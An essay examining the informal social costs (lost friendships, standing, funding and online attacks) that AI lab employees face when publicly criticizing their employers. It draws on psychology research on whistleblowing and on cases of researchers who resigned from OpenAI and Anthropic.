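# Social and community costs for AI employees who criticize their employers

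## Which communities do AI lab employees belong to, and what can those communities withhold?

When employees of companies that build frontier AI models criticize their employers in public, they face formal employment risks, because the employer controls their job, pay, equity and references and may have claims against them under a contract. They can also lose things the employer doesn't control, such as friends, a room in a shared house, invitations, grants and the good opinion of people in their field, and strangers may attack them online. These social and community costs deserve separate attention in AI because some of the leading companies' founders and early employees came from small communities that worried about the technology long before it was lucrative.

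AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are usually called labs. A critic here is a current or former lab employee who publicly faults the lab. Someone who faults the labs but has never worked at one is an outside critic. The best-known recent critic is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026, warning in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views, according to *Effective Altruism*, an October 2026 explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard.

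### Three circles

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. AFP lists its main causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI. Two EA institutions are often mentioned in connection with the labs. Giving What We Can began in Oxford in 2009 with 23 people who pledged to give away 10% of their income for life, and almost 11,500 people in 120 countries have now signed, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded AI safety work since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

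The rationalist community grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Its members value careful reasoning, and Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its membership overlaps heavily with that of EA, according to The Standard. The New York Times described Lighthaven, an old hotel in downtown Berkeley, as the group's de facto headquarters, in a passage reproduced in The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*. Some people come to the community very young. Sonia Joseph, whose story opens Huet's Bloomberg Businessweek article (Huet 2023, *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*), was 14 when she first read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction whose hero tests spells by experiment. Someone who joins that young may have had friends in the community for ten years before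 any lab offers them a job, and so has a lot to lose there.

The Bay Area tech scene is the largest and loosest of the three. The economics blog Noahpinion describes a subculture of youngish people in San Francisco and the peninsula who often live in group houses and cluster around the AI industry, part of it in a district that the investor Amber Yang named "Cerebral Valley". Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* quotes the researcher Toby Shorin, who thinks group houses play "a pretty key role" in forming the social capital that the city depends on. If he is right, a person who has to move out of one also loses a source of introductions.

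The social and professional circles around an AI lab can overlap closely. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the grant, Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder counted its staff's existing "informal relationships" with people at OpenAI in the grant's favour, since they would help the two organizations talk to each other.

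A junior researcher at OpenAI who fell out with that household over safety would have fallen out with a more senior colleague, a board member and the head of a large funder of AI safety work. The researcher could have lost a friend, a hearing and a grant over a single quarrel, without the employer doing anything. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that anyone there punished anyone.

The ties carried over to Anthropic, which the Amodeis and five others founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic. Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, and his co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also signed it. So has Amanda Askell, who drafted the principles of behaviour for Anthropic's model Claude and was formerly married to Will MacAskill, one of the founders of EA. Another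 co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 blog post entitled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, traces his bond with Dario Amodei to a car ride they spent as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes do the most good. Staff have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, including Carlsmith (2025), who wrote about it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor now serving a sentence for fraud, was an early investor in Anthropic.

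Social costs depend on who knows whom, so Dario Amodei's statement that he is not part of EA doesn't bear much on them, though it may be a fair account of his beliefs. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong in early 2026 that many Anthropic employees "are socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the kind of non-profit that might review the company's safety claims. A critic who leaves Anthropic for a safety non-profit could therefore one day depend on donations from former colleagues.

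### Who is outside them

None of this describes the typical lab employee. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts Anthropic's staff at 5,300. At least 50 current and former employees have signed the 10% pledge, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported by Infobae. If all 50 still worked there, they would make up less than 1% of the company, though many people sympathetic to EA never sign anything. Conference attendance also suggests that active involvement is rare. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, Transformer reports, more than twice as many as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, so those four had fewer than 15 between them. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, who may have gone only to recruit. About half of Anthropic's staff use its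 scheme for matching donations of shares, but this doesn't show a tie to EA, since they can give the shares to a hospital, for example.

The overlap is greatest among Anthropic's leaders and early hires. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reports that most of those early hires came from the AI safety community and many from EA. The overlap falls quickly among the thousands who joined later and, judging by the conference figures, is much smaller at the other labs. An engineer whose friends date from college and whose partner works in a hospital loses very little if Berkeley's AI safety and EA circles disapprove of her. Socially, she mostly risks losing the company of her coworkers and perhaps some goodwill in the wider tech scene.

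People inside the overlap also disagree about the labs. In the run-up to Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, Nolan reports, prominent figures in AI safety broke with the company openly. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Resigning in protest presumably raises a person's standing among people who share that view. Coxon, who addressed a protest outside his former employer's headquarters on the day of the debut, comes from the same movement as some of the people he left behind. Both he and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, signed the giving pledge, if Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) has the names right. Sharing a pledge doesn't make them friends, but it is a reason to be wary of saying that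 "the community" does something to a critic, because often part of it is cold to the critic while another part is delighted.

Accelerationists are a separate community who believe AI should advance as fast as possible and oppose most efforts to slow it. Their best-known label, "effective accelerationism" or "e/acc", plays on the name of effective altruism. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* recounts that the label began to reach the mainstream after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Some accelerationists work in the Bay Area and share parties and investors with the other communities there. But a critic from the safety side probably has few close friends among them to lose, and is more likely to meet them as hostile strangers online.

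### What counts as an informal sanction

An informal sanction is a penalty that friends, peers, funders or strangers, rather than the employer, impose on someone for criticizing the employer. They may take something away from the critic or withhold it, but the criticism has to be the reason, and that is nearly always the hard part to establish.

Such penalties come in four forms. The most private is lost friendship, as when a friend stops returning calls or a housemate makes it clear that the critic should move out. Lost standing means that a community trusts, invites, listens to and recommends the critic less. This can happen even if she keeps every friend, so people may still invite her to dinner but not recommend her for a job. Lost funding means that a grantmaker or donor refuses, reduces or does not renew support that the critic would otherwise have had. Public attack includes ridicule,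 insinuation, threats and the exposure of private details, and it comes mostly from people who have never met the critic.

One form can lead to another, as when an online attack makes a cautious funder nervous. Some forms are also much easier to document than others. Anyone can read a public attack years later, but often only two people know that a friendship ended, and they may not agree on why. A count of known cases will therefore make strangers look like the main danger, whether or not they are.

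An employee's own word is decent evidence of the fear that keeps them quiet, but much weaker evidence of how other people would have reacted if they had spoken. Nobody can observe that reaction when the criticism was never published. Employees might be staying silent by mistake, dreading a shunning that would never come. Or the people who speak might be those with the most secure friendships and savings, in which case their mild experiences would be a poor guide to what would have happened to the colleagues who stayed quiet.

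The social costs also depend on whether the critic still works at the lab. Every day, a current employee sees the people she has criticized, and their coldness can affect her project assignments and performance reviews, turning an informal sanction into a formal one. A former employee no longer faces those reviews, but she has lost daily contact with her colleagues, as anyone who changes jobs does. If she then loses touch with some of them, part of that would have happened anyway. She may also need the outside community more, since her next salary could depend on a grant.

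### Four hard cases

Two friends who used to eat together every week argue repeatedly about whether Anthropic ought to exist, and by spring they no longer call each other. One of them has publicly criticized the company and then lost a friend, but friendships also end over religion and politics, and most people wouldn't call that a punishment. The loss looks more like a sanction if the friend could have lived with the opinion but objected to the critic voicing it publicly. It would be evidence of this if the friend had heard the same view in private for years and left only when the critic published an article, stays close to others who hold the view quietly, or has urged mutual acquaintances to keep away. Without such evidence, the loss is a consequence of disagreement, though it may hurt just as much, and the prospect of it may be just as likely to keep other employees silent.

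A colleague who stops discussing work with a critic who has left the lab may only be respecting confidentiality, which lab staff owe their employer whatever a former coworker's reason for leaving. If the colleague is equally silent about work with people who left without criticizing the lab, and still sees the critic socially, there is no penalty. There is more reason to suspect one if the colleague also avoids subjects that no contract covers, or if the silence began when the critic published an essay rather than when the critic left months earlier. In a mixed case, the colleague still likes the critic but worries about what a manager would think if the two had lunch, and the critic loses a friend because of pressure from the employer.

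Funders often decline proposals, especially weak ones, so it is hard to prove that a rejection was punishment for criticism. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. Elmore is a campaigner and not a lab employee, but any critic who was refused a grant would face the same problem of proof. The family ties between Anthropic and the funder's co-founder make the suspicion reasonable to raise, but they don't prove it. Useful evidence would include the reviewers' notes, how the funder treated proposals of similar quality from people who had never criticized a lab, and whether anyone close to the lab had a say. If the proposal is itself for a campaign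 against the labs, a refusal is harder to interpret, because the funder may sincerely think the campaign won't work. A better sign of a sanction would be a refusal to fund the same applicant's work on something unrelated, when the funder would gladly have backed someone else to do it.

Some commentators ask who paid the critic. This is an ordinary question in this field. Open Philanthropy answered it unprompted in 2017, when it disclosed who lived with whom, and readers are entitled to ask it of a former employee who now draws a salary from a donor with views on AI. Calling it an attack requires knowing whether the commentator had any evidence of payment, whether they asked the same of people who defend the lab (who may own shares in it), and whether they dropped the question once it was answered. A commentator who keeps repeating it after a full reply, and never addresses the substance of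 the criticism, is trying to lower the critic's standing. But even when nobody intends a penalty, five hundred strangers each asking once in good faith can leave the critic spending a miserable week answering them.

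## Why would friends and colleagues punish someone for criticizing an employer?

Friends may turn cold toward a critic because they think she is wrong about the lab. They may also feel betrayed, and colleagues who stayed may feel accused, and neither reaction depends much on whether she is right. Psychologists have studied both reactions, mostly in students and online workers. They have also found that groups sometimes accept criticism from a member that they would reject from an outsider.

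### Betrayal

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) defines whistleblowing as reporting someone's unethical behaviour to a third party, and treats it as a conflict between fairness and loyalty, which most people value. Fairness requires treating everyone alike, including a friend who has done wrong, while loyalty requires favouring one's own group, so a person who reports a friend puts fairness ahead of loyalty.

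In the first of their five studies, 83 people recruited online said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to fatally stabbing someone. On a 7-point scale, their average willingness was 5.32 if the offender was a stranger, 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close relative. People who ranked fairness above loyalty were more willing to report overall, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28.

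The last study came closer to real behaviour. The researchers asked 157 online workers to write about why people on their platform should be fair to one another, or why they should be loyal. Each worker then saw a sloppy piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and said whether that person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block them from future studies. On these questions, workers who had written about fairness averaged 4.36 out of 7, and those who had written about loyalty averaged 3.72. The gap is small, a little over a third of a standard deviation, but writing a short essay was enough to produce it.

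All five studies concern people deciding whether to report. None of them measured how friends treat someone who has reported, so the claim that friends punish critics is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. People who would feel disloyal if they reported a friend will presumably hold it against someone else who does. Waytz and colleagues cite research on children that points the same way. Toddlers sometimes regard telling on someone as a good deed, whereas adolescents, who care much more about belonging to a group, react badly to peers who do it. Friends also have a practical reason to avoid the critic. A colleague who confided her doubts about a product launch over dinner may wonder whether those doubts will appear in the critic's next essay.

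### Accusation

Frank Serpico, a New York police officer in the 1960s and early 1970s, took evidence of his colleagues' corruption to the New York Times. Outsiders admired him, but he was shot, possibly in a set-up by other officers. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) uses his story to introduce the moral rebel, someone who refuses on principle to do what the people around them are doing.

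The best-known experiments on such people use a detective task that Reinhart describes. Undergraduates imagine a burglary and choose the most likely culprit from three photographs with descriptions. Two suspects are white. The third is black and has a criminal record and no alibi, so nearly everyone picks him. The students then see a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who either picked the black suspect too or refused to choose because they found the task offensive. Finally, the students say how much they respect this person and how much they would like them as a friend or project partner.

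*The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) found that the students' opinion of the refuser depended on what they had just done themselves. Students who had accused the black suspect preferred someone who had done the same to the refuser. Students who only looked on did not share this preference, and in a related experiment, about a speech that went against the speaker's own convictions, onlookers clearly preferred the person who refused to give it. The largest version of the detective task had 117 participants, all men. Those who had gone along with it liked a fellow complier better than a refuser by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, according to Replication Index's review, *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*.

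The refuser had said nothing about the students who complied, but they seem to have felt reproached anyway. *Do-gooder derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2012) summarizes evidence that students' expectation that the refuser would dislike them explained the link between complying and disliking the refuser. In other words, people who think somebody looks down on them reject that person first. The last of the 2008 experiments tested this by having some students write for eight minutes about a time they had shown a quality they were proud of. Those students did not resent the refuser, presumably because being reminded of their own decency gave them less need to run down someone else.

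A large project to repeat published psychology experiments ran that last study again with 75 online participants and counted the result as a failure. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a later attempt that also failed. However, the project's repeat was not a very good test. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*, points out that the self-affirming essays had a median length of 112 words in the original study but only 29 online. The supposed peer was also typically 15 years older or younger than the participant, and a reproach from someone so different is easier to dismiss. Participants in the repeat still liked the complier better than the refuser, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

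Replication Index criticizes both the original studies and the project's repeat. It argues that too many of the original results only just reached statistical significance, which suggests selective reporting, and that the repeat had too few participants to detect an effect of realistic size. The resentment probably exists, since it appeared in all four original studies and, more weakly, in the repeat, but it is probably smaller than the most striking of those studies suggested. In their review of the wider literature on whistleblowing, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) cite several other studies in which people who had taken part in questionable conduct disparaged those who spoke out against it.

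### Members who misbehave and members who complain

Groups can be harder on their own members than on outsiders. Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens called this the black sheep effect in 1988, after asking Belgians to judge fellow Belgians and North Africans. The Belgians rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans.

*Black sheep and expectancy violation* reports a version with live encounters, in which White participants played a team game with a Black or a White partner who helped the team succeed or fail. They tended to judge the White partner more favorably after good play and more harshly after bad play, but the difference was reliable only after bad play. It was largest among participants who identified strongly with their racial group. Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues also link the harshness to how strongly people identify with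 the group. Pinto et al. propose that members who flout the group's norms threaten the other members' good opinion of themselves, which members who uphold the norms bolster.

This evidence suggests that someone who has spent ten years in effective altruism and then denounces a lab her friends believe in should fare worse with them than a senator who makes the same speech. Yet experiments on criticism itself point the other way. *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports three experiments on how group members respond to criticism and finds, as its title suggests, that they accept it more readily from insiders than from outsiders. In a later study, described by the University of Queensland (2004), Australians read an interview transcript in which the speaker called Australians uncultured, racist towards Aborigines and intolerant of Asians. Most readers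 agreed with the remarks when the speaker was identified as Australian, but readers became defensive when the speaker was identified as a foreigner, whether or not the foreigner had spent time in Australia.

Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested whether people accept criticism of their group more readily from insiders because insiders know more about the group or because they belong to it. Belonging mattered more, because readers assumed that a fellow member wanted the group to improve but were suspicious of an outsider's motives. However, Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judge that most of the classic studies had too few participants. They also note that bystanders with no stake in either group think it improper for outsiders to criticize, so part of the insider's advantage may come from a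 general norm about who may criticize.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different behaviour. The unlikeable Belgian and the bad teammate had let the group down, while the Australian in the transcript was criticizing the group, apparently for its own good. How a lab's critic is treated should therefore depend on whether her friends think she is letting the group down or trying to improve it. Many rationalists pride themselves on arguing in the open, and may see a careful public critique as what a good member does. The same people may see a viral post as poor reasoning, and judge a friend more harshly for it than they would a journalist.

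She may also have stopped being an insider without noticing. After she resigns, her former colleagues can start to think of her as someone who used to work there, much as the Australians thought of the well-travelled foreigner. If the comparison holds, they will be less patient with her than she expects, despite her years of experience. But she is still a member of the effective altruist or rationalist community, and can still benefit from the assumption that she means well.

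Lab critics also differ from the speaker in the transcript in that much of what they publish is meant for people outside the group. Friends who would have welcomed the same points in an internal memo may object to seeing them in a newspaper, where regulators and competitors can use them.

### Tight circles

The reasons so far apply to each friend individually. In a circle where most people know each other, friends also influence one another's reactions in two ways.

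If a critic's friends don't know one another, some of them will never hear what she wrote, and the rest will judge it for themselves. A post with millions of readers will reach all of them either way, but a close-knit group also passes on gossip about it, such as who felt hurt, who thinks she did it for attention and who has stopped inviting her.

A critic can also lose contact with several people because of one person's decision. For example, a friend may be willing to keep seeing her but leave her off the guest list for his birthday party because her former manager is coming. She then misses seeing a dozen people that evening.

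Suppose a critic has 20 close ties, 12 in the lab's circle and 8 elsewhere. After she speaks out, each of the 12 has a 0.25 probability of lapsing, and each of the other 8 has a 0.05 probability. On average, she would lose 12 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.05 = 3.4 ties. This average is the same whether the 12 friends decide separately or all follow one another, but if they all follow one another, she has a 0.25 probability of losing all 12, which would be extremely unlikely if they decided separately.

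| | The 12 decide separately | The 12 stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, out of all 20 ties | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance of losing none of the 12 | about 3% | 75% |
| Chance of losing at least 6 of the 12 | about 5% | 25% |
| Chance of losing all 12 | about 1 in 17 million | 25% |

If the 12 friends decide separately, the critic will almost certainly lose at least one but keep most of them. If they all act together, she will probably keep everyone, but she has a one-in-four chance of losing them all. The average loss is three friends in both cases, yet an employee who could accept losing three might reasonably stay silent to avoid the risk of losing all 12. The example holds the average fixed to isolate the effect of acting together. Real circles fall somewhere between the two cases, and a tight circle may also raise the average loss because more of the friends hear the gossip.

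A tight-knit community can also protect a critic. If one well-liked person keeps inviting her, everyone else finds it easier to do the same, which is partly why the 75% is as high as it is.

The example also shows that a few interviews can mislead. Suppose that friends do move together, so that each critic has a 25% chance of losing the whole circle, and that a journalist interviews four critics. There is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none of the four has lost their circle, and the journalist would then conclude that there was no danger. If all four had lost their circles, the journalist would overestimate the danger just as badly.

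There is little direct evidence about networks of friends and colleagues. *Emotional reactions to deviance in groups* reports two studies in which people who departed from their group's line felt more rejected when more members reacted with anger. Feeling rejected usually made them less willing to conform afterwards, but it could make them more willing if they had departed only slightly and expected their next decision to be public. This suggests that collective anger may bring a mild dissenter back into line and drive a serious critic further away. But the studies looked at reactions inside one group over a short time, and no friendships were at stake.

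### From experiments to AI labs

Most participants in these experiments were judging someone they had never met and had nothing to lose by rating the person poorly. A critic's friends have known her for years. They may forgive a disagreement that would ruin a stranger's reputation, or they may feel more betrayed because they were close. The experiments don't show which is more likely, and they are better evidence about who is likely to resent a critic, and what provokes them, than about how many friendships end. There is no way to convert a gap of 0.6 of a standard deviation on a liking scale into the probability that a housemate asks someone to leave, so the 0.25 in the invented example has no empirical basis.

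Whistleblowing cases in other industries provide evidence of actual consequences over years, but they usually involve a different kind of complaint. A hospital employee who reports billing fraud is alleging that particular people broke the law, which an investigator can check. Much criticism of AI labs concerns conduct that is legal but that the critic considers reckless. Her colleagues may have considered the same risks and honestly reached the opposite conclusion, so some of their coldness will be ordinary disagreement. Her friends are also more likely than the hospital employee's to include people who decide on her next grant. The resentment of coworkers who took part in the criticized conduct probably does carry over from other industries, because it comes from having gone along with the conduct, whatever it was.

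Even in ordinary organizations, the evidence on employees who object on moral grounds is conflicting, according to Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016). Some studies find resentment, but research on punishment suggests that an objection can remind people of values they share, and that witnesses may approve.

### What to expect at the labs

The coldest reactions should come from people who made the same choice as the critic and stayed. A safety researcher who has worried about AI risk for years, and has told himself that it is better to be on the inside, has much more reason to feel accused when a colleague resigns over it than an engineer who took the job for the salary and has never worried about the risk. The researcher is in roughly the position of the student who has just handed in the form, even though he is also the colleague who agrees with her most. People in the same community who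 turned down a job at the lab should be warmer, because her resignation confirms their decision.

This would be hard to test cleanly. People who stay differ from people who never joined in what they know and own, as well as in what they have done, and some will be cold to the critic because they have seen evidence that she has not. A better test would compare two groups of colleagues who stayed, those who once shared her doubts and those who never had any. If the second group were colder, simple disagreement would be the better explanation.

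Loyalty to a mission can help a critic where loyalty to a firm would not. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, and van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that deciding whether to blow the whistle involves choosing between loyalties as well as between loyalty and fairness. In their account, reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make them less reluctant to speak up. Many early employees joined a lab because they wanted AI to go well for humanity. A critic can tell them that she is still committed to that aim and that the company has drifted from it, an argument that would mean little to staff at a firm that promised them only a salary.

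A critic's appeal to the mission can also backfire, because it works only on people who can imagine the mission succeeding without the lab. Someone who believes the lab is humanity's best chance will see an attack on it as an attack on the mission, and may be less forgiving than an employee who merely likes his firm. Shared ideals should therefore divide a critic's friends more sharply than an ordinary workplace would, making some more loyal to her and others more hostile, depending on what they already thought of the lab.

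How harshly a critic is punished should depend on her tone and her target. If listeners tolerate criticism from an insider because they assume she wants to help, they will tolerate it less when she seems vengeful or self-promoting. In experiments where teams had to make a business decision, a member who argued for the ethical option moved the team towards it whether she was angry or sympathetic, but the others disliked her more when she was angry. A critic may therefore have to choose between a tone that keeps her friends and one that gets the public's attention.

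The target of an employee's criticism determines how many people feel accused, and how personally. If she writes that the board should publish its safety evaluations, she implicates a handful of directors, whereas writing that nobody with a conscience could work at the company implicates every friend who does. Naming one person spares most of the staff, but in a tight circle that person is likely to be a friend of her friends, and the scenarios about reporting friends and relatives suggest that people find an accusation most disloyal when it falls on someone close.

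## Do employees who criticize their labs lose friends and standing?

The evidence comes from a handful of people who left a lab and wrote about it, from their former colleagues' public statements, and from forum discussions among people wondering whether to criticize anyone. Most critics who became well known seem to have kept or gained standing in the AI safety community. It is much harder to find out what happened to their friendships, and the most detailed accounts of fear of social consequences come from people who kept quiet.

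### Coxon and the colleagues he left

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the seven posts announcing his resignation on 8 September 2026, he said several things that might lose a person friends. He reported that executives and senior researchers were more afraid in private than they let on to the press. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway. He also asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

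Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, answered him the next day. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI. The Associated Press article *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) also counted two current Anthropic employees who replied in agreement.

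The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that two safety staff at OpenAI posted that they too thought the labs should slow down. On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

They agreed with Coxon about the danger, but less clearly about the company. Coxon had written that neither lab was acting responsibly, and Hubinger's "trying its best" reads as a polite refusal to go that far. Coxon also thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei had just published an essay in which he ruled out halting training. Paddo concludes that the chief executive gave up nothing by agreeing. That may be true of company policy, but his agreement probably mattered socially, because an employee who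 wanted to have lunch with Coxon that week had less reason to worry about what a manager would think.

By the reasoning behind the moral-rebel experiments, Hubinger should have been among the coldest, because he had worried about AI risk for years and stayed, and a colleague had just resigned over the same worry. Perhaps the students in those experiments were caught off guard, whereas a safety researcher at Anthropic has argued many times about whether to work there and has an answer ready, so a resignation may not feel like much of a reproach. Hubinger may also have felt reproached and dealt with it by also defending the company.

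Three named researchers are also a very small share of a company of about 5,300. People who agreed with Coxon had a reason to post, while anyone who was hurt or angry could stop answering his messages without a reporter knowing. The replies that made the news came mostly from people still at the labs, so they can't be compared with replies from people who had turned down a lab job, who should have been warmer.

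Coxon's fame may also have given him protection that a critic with few readers would lack. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Paddo recalls silence from inside the companies after those earlier resignations. Anthropic's leaders would have found it awkward to disparage a man whom senators were quoting, especially when several of their own researchers had just backed him.

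Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, called the replies a preference cascade, in which many people hold a view but think it risky to voice until a few speak up and the others discover that it is safe. If this is what happened, each reply made it less risky to agree with Coxon. Hubinger took the largest risk, since he could not have known on 9 September that Amodei would say something similar four days later. But he also held a senior position, so a junior engineer can't infer much about her own risk from his example.

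It is unclear how many friends Coxon had at Anthropic. Paddo cites a report that he joined in July 2026 but also says he worked there for four months, and some of his detractors say six weeks. By any of these accounts, most of the colleagues he had known for long were at OpenAI. He doesn't mention friends in his posts, and he did not respond to the Associated Press's messages that week. Strangers criticized him more harshly than his colleagues did, at least in public.

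### Critics who left OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, after two years as a governance researcher, and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though this put his equity at risk. The safety community treated him as something of a hero. A forum user called his refusal a public service and suggested that funders give him money or "social reward". TIME profiled him in its series on influential people in AI. In 2025, the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which has close ties to effective altruism, interviewed him at length on its podcast and made a video of *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote about how humans could lose control of AI.

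Kokotajlo also stayed in touch with at least one colleague who had left. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone on LessWrong asked him why. By June he had signed the "right to warn" letter, in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind accused the leading companies of putting profits before safety, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024). Two months later he and Kokotajlo told the sponsor of a California AI safety bill in a joint letter that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Fortune (2024) reported. Coworkers who leave over the same worry can support each other and become closer friends.

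When Jan Leike left that May, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Ryan Lowe, who had worked closely with him at OpenAI, called him "an amazing human being". So not everyone who had known Leike kept the silence that paddo noticed. But praising a man's character is much easier than endorsing his complaint, especially for an employee of the company he is criticizing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is different, because OpenAI fired him. The official reason was a leak. He says the company also objected to how he had talked about policy outside it, including a direct message to a friend predicting that governments would take over the development of the most advanced AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that several dozen former colleagues confirmed such conversations were normal at OpenAI. If the number is right, he had not become an outcast among them. But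 if an employer can hold a private chat with a friend against someone, a cautious employee will say less to her friends in the field, and those friendships may suffer before she has criticized anybody.

Steven Adler left OpenAI more quietly and then warned publicly about the race to build AI that matches human abilities. Fortune (2025) presented his fears alongside those of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who compares the race to running towards the edge of a cliff. Having a professor of Russell's rank make the same argument helps a critic's standing.

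All of this shows how the public, or a movement, received these men, but not whether anyone at OpenAI stayed friends with them. Timing and the choice of lab probably helped them too. By mid-2024, many people in AI safety already distrusted OpenAI and were receptive to criticism of it. OpenAI's critics could also move to Anthropic, which a defender on LessWrong described in 2025 as "peppered with" the kind of people who had quit OpenAI in protest. A safety researcher who leaves Anthropic in protest has no obvious equivalent lab to join. More of her friends are likely to work at the company she is criticizing, and her former colleagues include people who would have welcomed her if she had come from OpenAI.

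### Kind farewells

Some people who resign on principle take visible care not to hurt their colleagues. Caitlin Kalinowski led robotics at OpenAI until March 2026, when she left over its agreement with the Pentagon. She objected that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human authorization. Fortune (2026) reported that she wrote, "This was about principle, not people," and added that she had deep respect for Sam Altman and the team.

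Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, was gentler still. On his last day, 9 February 2026, he posted his resignation letter on X and then went in to work. A few days later he republished it as *Why I Left Anthropic*. The letter thanks his colleagues for the "considerable kindness" of the company's culture, and a footnote names three of them to whom he read a poem on a team retreat. His criticism takes up a couple of sentences. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organization, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had detailed his concerns in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing.

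So his colleagues had probably heard a fuller version of the criticism months earlier, and he mentions no falling-out over it. But he wrote the letter before most of them could react to its publication, and then announced a period of silence.

The tone of his letter put off some strangers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked its footnotes and poetry, and quoted an X user who thought the letter had "main character energy".

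Coxon was much harsher than Sharma or Kalinowski, yet he received the most agreement from people still at the labs. Experiments on teams would have predicted an easier time for Sharma and Kalinowski, since they suggest that an angry objector is less liked than a sympathetic one. Coxon most likely received more agreement because he made claims a colleague could confirm or deny. There was little for Hubinger to call correct in Sharma's statement that the world was in peril from a whole series of interconnected crises. Coxon was also careful about his targets. He accused two companies of recklessness but named no individuals, and he described the motives of his colleagues at Anthropic in terms they might accept themselves. Colleagues might have reacted quite differently to a harsh post about particular coworkers.

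### Doubts that never became criticism

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic when it had about forty people. He published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) more than three years after he left, and warns in it that he was in a junior role, is reconstructing conversations from memory, and has changed some personal details. Within weeks of starting, he doubted that the company's commercial work was worthwhile and that its approach to alignment would work for more powerful systems. He suppressed these doubts, even though he describes the leadership as very responsive to criticism and his colleagues as brilliant.

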